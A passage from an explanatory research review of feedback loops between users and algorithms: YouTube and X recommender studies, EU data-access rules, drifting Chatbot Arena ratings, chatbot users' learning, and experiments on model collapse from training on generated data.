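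Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticize earlier audits for lacking a viewer who ignores recommendations, but their own control doesn't ignore them either. Their experiment measures what would happen if a person stopped choosing videos and let YouTube choose. This is a useful counterfactual for someone who leaves autoplay on, but it doesn't show what the same person would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

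Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the control account replays. In the weekly equation from the section on logs, influence changes a user's interest by a(e − p), where p is the user's current interest and e is the feed's content. If p is 0.20 and e is 0.15, the feed now lowers the user's interest. But if e was 0.40 some years ago, the feed may have raised p from 0.05 to 0.20. With no organic change, the newer feed would eventually bring p down to 0.15, which is still three times its original level. The accounts can show that e is now below p, but not whether an earlier feed raised p.

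YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that the changes cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. People who developed their tastes before then did so under different recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that their findings apply only to the period after the changes, since nobody can recreate the old version of YouTube to test it.

The centrist histories provide better evidence against a strong effect on taste. Accounts that copied centrists' viewing histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations didn't drift towards extremes, as they should have if the recommendations routinely drew moderate viewers that way. This makes it unlikely that, in early 2023, someone could become a heavy far-right viewer just by watching whatever YouTube recommended next. It doesn't rule out slower change over years, or change in people who pick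 the most partisan videos from each list of recommendations.

Timing may also have affected the gap. The control accounts watched videos that people had chosen in 2021 and 2022, while the other accounts got YouTube's recommendations from early 2023. Viewing before the American elections of November 2022 may have been more political than anything YouTube would have recommended a few months later. Some of the measured preference could therefore come from changes in world events.

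The speed at which the sidebar adjusts doesn't show how quickly viewers' interests change. The researchers programmed the test accounts to stop watching far-right videos all at once. A real person might take much longer to change, or might never try the 30 moderate videos.

### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

Measuring how a recommender changes political attitudes requires real people, because a program that clicks by a fixed rule has no attitudes to change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) measured this with X users, without the company's help, in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

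The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X to install a browser extension, a small program that can change web pages. When a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The extension then displayed the feed, reordered for some participants. Everyone waited about three seconds when first opening the feed, so the delay couldn't reveal who was getting a changed version.

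The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. The extension couldn't search all of X, so these posts came from other participants' feeds. Everyone saw an unchanged feed for the first three days, and the changes ran for the next seven. Of the 1,662 people who qualified in the summer of 2024, 1,256 finished.

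Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, before the experiment and again the day after it ended. Short surveys also appeared between posts. The table compares each treated group with its own control group and gives 95% confidence intervals.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished (treated and control) | 727 | 529 |
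| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

The intervals for both next-day results nearly include zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. They are more convincing together because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants also said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

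The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. One experiment changed exposure about four times as much as the other, yet the effects on warmth were similar. Inserted posts may have more influence than the ones people normally see, or the true effects may differ more than the estimates, since the intervals are wide. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. That growth has lasted, but participants answered no questions more than a day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness had already disappeared by the final survey.

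Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how much people used X, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostility at little cost to its business. The experiment may have been too small to support this. People who saw more hostile posts reposted at about twice the rate of their control group (1.07% of posts compared with 0.52%), and even that difference was not statistically significant.

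Unlike the study with YouTube accounts, this experiment measured algorithmic influence on people. It estimated the effect of one kind of post, not of X's algorithm as a whole, and covered only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Re-ranking may also have changed which posts X selected, because X's recommender could continue learning from participants' clicks on the altered feed. If people who saw fewer hostile posts also clicked on fewer, X might have started selecting fewer for them. Researchers can check for this by comparing X's original selections for the treated and control groups on the last day, since the extension receives those selections before changing them.

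### What outsiders can log

A browser extension can record which recommendations a person is shown, which panel data on visited pages can't. But it works only in the browser where it's installed, so it misses whatever the person sees in a phone app, as Nielsen's panel data also did.

Platforms used to give researchers more access to data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying public posts, in 2024. These changes had little effect on the data available about exposure, because public posts show what people wrote and not who saw it.

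Another option is data donation, in which users download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. These records can include phone activity and may go back years before the study began. But the file contains only what the company chooses to put in it. If it lists the videos a person watched but not the recommendations they were shown, it has the same weakness as panel data. Donors can also delete entries that embarrass them, and people who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse. Rare kinds of users are especially hard to study this way. Among the 4,583 people in Nielsen's panel who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 90 with heavy far-right viewing. A study with 500 equally active donors would include about ten such people, and fewer if they were less willing to share their histories.

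### Asking for the company's own records

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online services with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes to this data. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, such as posts and likes, which researchers request from the company. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, including logs of what people saw. For non-public data, researchers need a regulator's approval and must be studying a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children.

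The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the second route in detail. It gives examples of data that researchers can request, including each person's exposure and engagement history, the data used to personalise recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests. Exposure histories would fill the main gap in panel data, and A/B tests would provide the randomised comparisons that panels and test accounts lack.

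Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its European base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The deciding regulator normally has 80 working days to check the applicants' university affiliation, independence from commercial interests, funding, security arrangements and need for the data. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline and conditions, which may require researchers to analyse the data inside a secure system and not remove them.

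The company can ask for changes to a data request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities. Commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions but don't automatically justify a refusal. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their Dutch team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that its members were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment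 turned out to be non-binding. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still approved none of the applications, according to Bruns's summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The route had therefore produced no measurements of feedback loops almost a year after the portal opened.

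Public data have also been hard to get. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access. According to a tracker of applications cited in *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026), X had not given any researcher direct access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, speed up its checks on applicants and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. X has six months to make these changes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. However, the board that advises the Commission judged the overall plan insufficient.

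Researchers whose applications succeed would still rely on the company they are studying. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial, so applicants may have to guess what to ask for. The company also prepares the data itself, and Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledges in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* that researchers will need to check it against other sources. Browser extensions and data donations could help by letting researchers compare what a few hundred volunteers saw with the company's log for the same people.

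A company can also respond that the data don't exist. Researchers can ask for the results of an A/B test that a platform has already run, but the regulation doesn't oblige the platform to run a new one. If a platform has never kept a group of users on a different recommender for years, researchers can't learn from its records how doing so would have affected them.

The law may also open chatbots to outside study. According to Bruns, the EU has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine because the chatbot can search the web and the law has no separate category for AI services.

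## Records of chatbot use over time

Users sometimes complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes they are right. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT, which behaved differently on several tasks. But, as noted earlier, changes in the users or their questions can lead to the same complaints. Suppose users reject 20% of a chatbot's answers in January and 30% in June. Any of four changes could explain the increase:

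- The model changed. An update made its answers worse.
- The users changed. The same people now reject answers that they would have accepted in January.
- Different users arrived. January's users still reject 20%, but half of June's answers go to newcomers, who reject 40%.
- The questions changed. Users reject 10% of answers to easy questions and 40% of answers to hard ones, and the share of hard questions rose from a third to two-thirds.

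To separate these causes, researchers need people's judgements of an unchanged model, a way to follow the same people over time, and a measure of how hard the questions are, but few chatbot logs include all three.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes that one answer is better, that they are tied, or that "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

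Chen and colleagues used the site's public log to test whether the judges had changed. They kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions and could therefore serve as references. Some were dated versions that companies publish as unchanging, and others were open models with a single published set of parameters. The researchers compared each of the 2,231 pairs of models only with itself at other times, so the arrival of better models could not by itself produce a trend.

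For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 2.1). Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend is estimated from many short, overlapping series. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

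Across all votes on the site, including those on new models, the share rose only slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Someone who looked only at the overall share might have concluded that neither the models nor the voters had changed.

Voters' choices between two answers were more stable. A voter who rates two answers 6 and 4 out of 10 will pick the first if the passing mark is 5 and reject both if it is 7, but will still think the first is better. In 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed at about 66.5%, with an estimated trend of 0.00. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share would have moved towards 50%. It fell in 2023, to as much as 9.4 points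 below its level in May, when the site had few votes and few models. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore starts in about December 2023.

### Models, questions, page or voters

The table shows how the estimate changes when Chen and colleagues restrict the comparison or hold something else constant.

| Comparison within the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points (standard error) |
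|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 (0.18) |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 (0.20) |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 (0.16) |
| Language, content and difficulty of prompts held constant | 1.63 (0.15) |
| Easy, single-turn English prompts only | 1.30 (0.17) |
| Frequently recurring prompts only | 1.61 (0.96) |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 (0.31) |
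| Same voter identifier over time | 1.90 (0.13) |
| Same voter identifier judging the same pair again | 2.30 (0.68) |
| First recorded votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 (0.13) |

A fixed model can still behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. The researchers therefore tracked the length of each model's answers, and only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed their stability test. The rise is smaller for pairs of these stable models, but voters also rejected those pairs less often on average (11.9%). Relative to that average, the rise is about the same as in the full data.

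The evidence on the questions is weaker because the log contains no prompt text. It has tags for seven kinds of difficulty, which a language model assigned to every prompt by the same criteria. Holding these tags constant hardly changes the trend. But the measured features of the prompts and conversations together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so questions could have become harder in ways the tags don't capture.

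Chen and colleagues calculate that the unmeasured features would have to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the measured ones to explain it. That figure holds only if a full description of the prompts would explain little more of the variation. If it could explain 10%, the figure would fall to 2.7. Votes on frequently recurring prompts come closest to a test that repeats the same questions, but there are too few of them to show whether unmeasured features explain the trend.

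The last three rows of the table concern the voters. Individual voters' own verdicts also show the rise, both among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month and among the much smaller group that judged the same pair twice, more than a month apart. This suggests that the trend didn't come only from stricter people joining the site. But several people can share an identifier, so some of the rise within identifiers may still come from a change in who was voting.

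Newcomers also became more likely to reject both answers. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived in August 2024 did so 11.6 percentage points more often than people who arrived in May 2023 and judged the same pair. Earlier recorded votes on the site cannot explain the difference, because neither group had any. The later arrivals may have used better AI elsewhere, or they may always have been more demanding.

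The researchers suspect that people's standards rise as they get used to better AI. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, but a slower change would fit the data. However, the average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line over those months, so researchers can't use the log to separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew steadily. They could test the explanation by randomly giving people stronger or weaker AI to use and then having them all judge the same saved answers.

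The study is a preprint about a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts and other curious visitors, and its data end in August 2024. The trend can't continue at the same rate indefinitely, because the share of rejections would rise from 17% to 100% in about four years.

### Subtracting the drift

A company can correct its ratings using frozen references, which are other models that never change. Suppose a chatbot's rejection rate rises from 15% in January to 22% in June, while the rate for the frozen references rises by 6 points. Then only 1 point of the chatbot's 7-point increase is specific to it.

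Chen and colleagues tested this on the eighteen frozen models with the most data. When each model was analyzed alone, seventeen seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then estimated the change in each calendar month from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted those changes from the model's results. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

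This shows that most of the drift was common to all the models. Voters may not have caused it, since harder questions or a new page design would also affect every model at once, and the subtraction would remove those effects too. The cause may not matter to a company that only wants to know whether its own model has got worse. But if users now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected rating shows how far it falls short, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected ratings.

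The drift also affects ratings that developers use for training. Suppose a developer collected ratings of short answers in 2023 and of equally good long answers a year later. At the rate of drift on Chatbot Arena, the long answers would have a rejection rate about 20 points higher. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings could learn that users dislike long answers, even though the gap came from the date. Side-by-side choices largely avoid this problem, just as they cancel out differences in how strict people are.

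Some developers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. These are absolute judgements, like "both are bad" votes, but the two may drift at different rates. Discarding old ratings is not always the right response to drift. A voter who rejects more answers may want more from a chatbot or may have become better at noticing mistakes, and the log doesn't record which. In the second case, the newer ratings are more accurate as well as harsher.

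### Experienced users and newcomers

People may also get better at using chatbots, which would make an unchanged model look better. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) looked for such learning in a sample of conversations with its chatbot Claude from 5 to 12 February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users were also 7 points more likely to be using Claude for work and, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, 8.7 points less likely to just give it an instruction. They also brought different tasks, and when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap in success shrank to about 3 points. When Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country,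 the gap was about 4 points.

Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but a single week of data can't show anyone learning. The experienced users may have been better at using the chatbot from the start, since early adopters are often unusual. The sample also leaves out everyone who signed up and then quit.

The survivorship bias described earlier could produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose half of a chatbot's new users have successful conversations 80% of the time, the other half 60% of the time, and nobody improves. If a fifth of the first group and three-fifths of the second leave within six months, the remaining users' average success rate is 73.3%, compared with 70% for new users.

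Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this error if those who explain the task more clearly are also more likely to keep using Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that early adoption and survivorship could both explain its result. Google's comparison of people with long and short exposure to its search ads, described earlier, was more reliable because Google assigned people to the groups at random, whereas people decide for themselves when to sign up for Claude.

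The measure of success is also uncertain, because Claude itself rated whether each conversation succeeded. If experienced users state their aims more explicitly, Claude may rate more of their conversations as successful even when the answers are no more useful to them.

### Following the same people

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* avoids part of this problem by comparing each person's early conversations with their later ones. It follows 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. To focus on new users, the researchers left out anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months. They also randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day to measure how overall use was changing.

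Overall use changed quickly. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large. Most of the difference came from newcomers, who behaved differently from the start than earlier arrivals had.

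From their first conversations, the frequent users also wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks than occasional users. These differences were about ten times as large as the changes in individual users over time. If Claude's users are similar, most of the gap in Anthropic's data comes from differences that experienced users had from the start, and little comes from what they have learned.

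The comparison has limits. The Copilot data are from 2024 and cover at most six months of each person's use, while some people had been using Claude for almost three years. Whether a task was "completed" is also a poor measure of skill. A language model decided which tasks counted as completed, and two people who labelled a sample themselves agreed on only 62% of the conversations. The averages could also hide people who changed in opposite directions.

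A log of requests can't show whether users' standards have changed. A user may ask for recipes in the same words all year while becoming much harder to please. The steady habits on Copilot are therefore compatible with the harsher votes on Chatbot Arena over the same months. Those habits are also weak evidence that the Arena voters' questions had not changed much, although the two sites attract different people.

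People settle on how they word their requests particularly early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They separated what people asked for from the phrases around it, such as "can you" or "I need". The most regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, about two in every three sessions, but within about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests.

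Users' early wording also predicted their later wording. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues call this priming and use a statistical model that allows for differences between users. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is fixed for each person, so the model can't separate a habit formed on the site from politeness the person already had. A chatbot company could distinguish the two by showing new users randomly chosen example prompts and checking whether the examples' wording persists.

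### Looking for a loop in WildChat

The studies so far concern only how people respond to chatbots. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to detect a whole feedback loop in ordinary conversations. They suspect that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then relearn them from what those people write. The range of ideas would shrink with each cycle, and a false belief could become permanent.

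In a mathematical model of this feedback loop, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate the same quantity. The AI weights each person's belief by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's belief by λ₂. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a false estimate.

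With 100 people, two weights of 0.11 are enough, because 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. A real chatbot with millions of users doesn't necessarily cross this threshold. If the AI divides a fixed total weight among its users, each person's share shrinks as the number of users grows, and the product stays the same.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for shrinking diversity in a version of WildChat with 837,989 conversations, after removing suspected automated requests from their main analysis. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad subjects near the root. Their main measure of diversity is

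D = 1 − log E[T/T(u,v)] / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and T(u,v) is the number in the smallest branch that contains both u and v, two concepts drawn at random from people's messages. If the two concepts usually have nothing in common, the smallest such branch is the whole tree and D is 1. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if every two share a branch of 100, D is 0.5.

The main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A general decline would be weak evidence about its cause, so the researchers checked whether the trend changed when models were updated. They argue that other influences, such as the spread of chatbots to new groups, usually change smoothly. If diversity starts to fall faster on the day a new version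 replaces an old one, the new version is a likely cause.

Diversity turned downwards on the main measure at all three updates with enough data, but the result was less consistent on other measures. At the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, only two of the six versions of the analysis showed a significant fall, and one weakly suggested a rise. Restoring the suspected automated requests strengthened the results, which suggests that such traffic can produce a similar pattern.

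The break points account for slow changes in users and tasks, but not sudden ones. For example, news of an update could bring different people to the site the same week. Qiu and colleagues partly address this by following the most active 1% of users and adjusting for who they were and when they wrote. Updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of this analysis, but the association was statistically significant in only two. On the main measure, which relied on 181 users, the P value was 0.07.

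Even a perfect comparison of the same people before and after a model update would not isolate the feedback loop, because an update changes many things at once. For example, if a new version refuses to discuss some religious questions and people stop asking them, the range of religious ideas in the log narrows even though the model has learned nothing from its users. People can also change how they write in response to a new model. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users started experimenting with their wording again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

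Qiu and colleagues assume the other half of the loop, that new versions learned from people similar to WildChat's users, because they don't know which conversations OpenAI used to train each version. They call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. Researchers could at least check how often such drops happen by chance by looking for them on dates without an update. Chen and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena and found that "both are bad" votes jumped about as much on 36 arbitrary dates as on the dates of major changes to the page.

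A company could test the loop directly by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data include recent user conversations. It would then randomly assign users to the two versions and compare the range of ideas in what each group writes. An update that introduced new refusals or a new style would affect both groups equally, so any difference between them would come from the conversations.

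## Experiments on models trained on model-generated data

A chatbot's output can also end up in the training data of later models when people publish it on the web and developers collect it. This can cause model collapse even if nobody's tastes or habits change, so researchers can study model collapse without human participants.

### A hundred heights, refitted a hundred times

Suppose adult heights follow a normal distribution with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. A simple model of heights consists of two numbers, an average and a variance. We estimate them from 100 real people by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the sample most probable. We then draw 100 artificial heights from the model, discard the real ones, fit a new model to the artificial heights, and repeat.

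Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sampled heights as the true average is. The estimated variance is therefore slightly too low on average. With 100 heights per fit, each fit multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 fits it is about 37% of the original. The model's average also drifts, and by then it is typically about 8 cm from the true average.

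Most runs keep less than the average of 37% of the variance, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. In the median run, about 13% remains. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the related argument that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models, since training a large language model many times and averaging the results is too expensive.

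Keeping the old data changes the outcome. The table gives the expected variance, as a percentage of the original, under three rules. In the middle column, every fit uses only artificial heights from the latest model, but the sample grows by 100 with each fit. In the last column, we keep the real heights and every artificial sample.

| Number of fits | Replace, 100 heights each time | Replace, with growing samples | Keep everything |
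|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 93% | 98.4% |

When we keep all the data, each new sample is a smaller part of the total, so its chance errors matter less. The losses in variance are roughly 1%, then 1/4 of 1%, then 1/9 of 1%, and they add up to about 1.64%. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the constant in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). With growing samples but no real data, the losses are 1%, 1/2 of 1%, 1/3 of 1% and so on. Their sum has no upper limit, so the variance keeps falling, though very slowly.

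Keeping the original heights stops the damage, but correcting the errors in the first sample takes new real data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a model that trains on a growing pool of real and generated data, with no labels to tell them apart. For each round, they multiply the fraction of the new batch that is real by the batch's share of the whole pool. The model converges to the truth exactly when the sum of these products grows without limit. If all batches are the same size and 1% of each is real, the product in round t is roughly 0.01/t, and the sum grows without limit. If the real fraction itself shrinks like 1/t, the sum is finite and some error remains permanently.

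Learning is still very slow when only a small share of the data is real. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the average converges at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly when more than half is. In their model, if 90% of each batch is generated, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data are real.

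### Replacing the data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made model collapse widely known. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. Rare cases are vulnerable because a sample can miss them entirely. A case that makes up 1% of the data is absent from about 37% of samples of 100. Once a sample misses it, a model that simply reproduces that sample's frequencies can never produce it again.

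In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated the process over several generations, with five runs in each condition.

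The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, did worse on real articles but still learned part of the task. Most of their text became more predictable to the original model, while a small part became so strange that the original model would never have produced it. In another condition, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

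The models also generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. In the height example, this is like replacing 100 random heights with 100 heights close to the average. Some of the lost variety could therefore come from beam search rather than from repeated training itself.

### Keeping the data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that existing web data doesn't disappear when someone trains a new model. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round of training, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

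The models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. This held for every model size and for both levels of randomness the researchers tried in generating the stories. Accumulating data also gives later models more text to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which the data were entirely model-generated but grew at the same rate. The error still rose, though more slowly, as the middle column of the table shows.

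GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original source, whether or not people wrote it. These simple stories may also have fewer rare cases to lose than ordinary writing.

In a test with images of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, and that some models collapse severely even when all the data are kept.

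### When a bias grows

A model can keep its outputs varied and still make a bias worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, where two-thirds of the labels in the training data are "nurse". If the pictures don't show which job each woman has, a model that always picks the more likely label will label every woman a nurse, which is how the bias grew in Glickman and Sharot's network. A model that picks labels at random, in the same proportions as its training data, will pick "nurse" two-thirds of the time and leave those proportions unchanged.

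Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose that in every round people label m new examples and the model labels k, and that the model's answers are more biased than its training data by at most δ (delta). The model's bias then never exceeds that of the original data by more than

δ(m + k)/m.

Suppose the training data are more biased than the original data by b, and the model adds a further bias of δ, so its answers exceed the original bias by b + δ. Each round's new data combine m human labels, which have no excess bias, with k model labels. The bias stops growing when b = (b + δ)k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m. With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, the excess bias settles at 4δ in the data and 5δ in the model's answers. An error of 1 percentage point could therefore grow to 5 points, but no further.

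Their experiments gave very different results depending on the initial error:

- In a set of small pictures, half of them dogs, an accurate classifier labelled 80% of the new pictures in each round. After 90 rounds, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 points. Its accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because it had more data, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.
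- In pictures of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already answered "female" about 90% of the time. After 16 rounds with 80% model labels, the figure was 97%. For activities associated with men, the bias grew in the other direction.
- GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences, and its completions made up 80% of the new data. With random sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the formula predicted.

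Most of the gender bias in the second experiment came from ordinary training, since the first model added 20 points before any feedback and the loop added only 7. The beam-search result exceeds the predicted limit because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone, and a model that always searches for the most likely text may have a larger error. This result also supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

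Taori and Hashimoto assume that the photographs people take and the labels they give don't change. If people who see thousands of automatic captions start labeling more women as nurses, the m human labels no longer counteract the model's bias, and the limit no longer holds.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether the same results show collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

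Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, traced this dispute to different definitions. They read 28 papers and found eight meanings of model collapse:

- a catastrophic increase in average error
- any increase in average error compared with training on real data
- an error that grows without limit
- variance that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how quickly error falls as data are added
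- the loss or blending of distinct groups in the data
- the disappearance of rare cases
- the appearance of things that never occur in real data

The heights show how much the choice matters. Here "error" means the average squared distance between the model's distribution and the true one.

| Definition | Replace, 100 heights each time | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase in error | Collapse | Collapse, but slight |
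| Error grows without limit | No collapse | No collapse |
| Variance shrinks to zero | Collapse | No collapse |
| Rare cases disappear | Collapse | Almost no change |

A small statistical choice can determine whether the error grows without limit. When many statisticians estimate a variance from 100 heights, they divide by 99 instead of 100 because dividing by 100 gives an estimate that is too low on average. Shumailov and colleagues use this corrected version in their theorem. With it, the variance of a typical run still shrinks to zero, but the error now grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows because the average wanders, not because rare cases are lost, although a reader could easily assume the two are causally linked.

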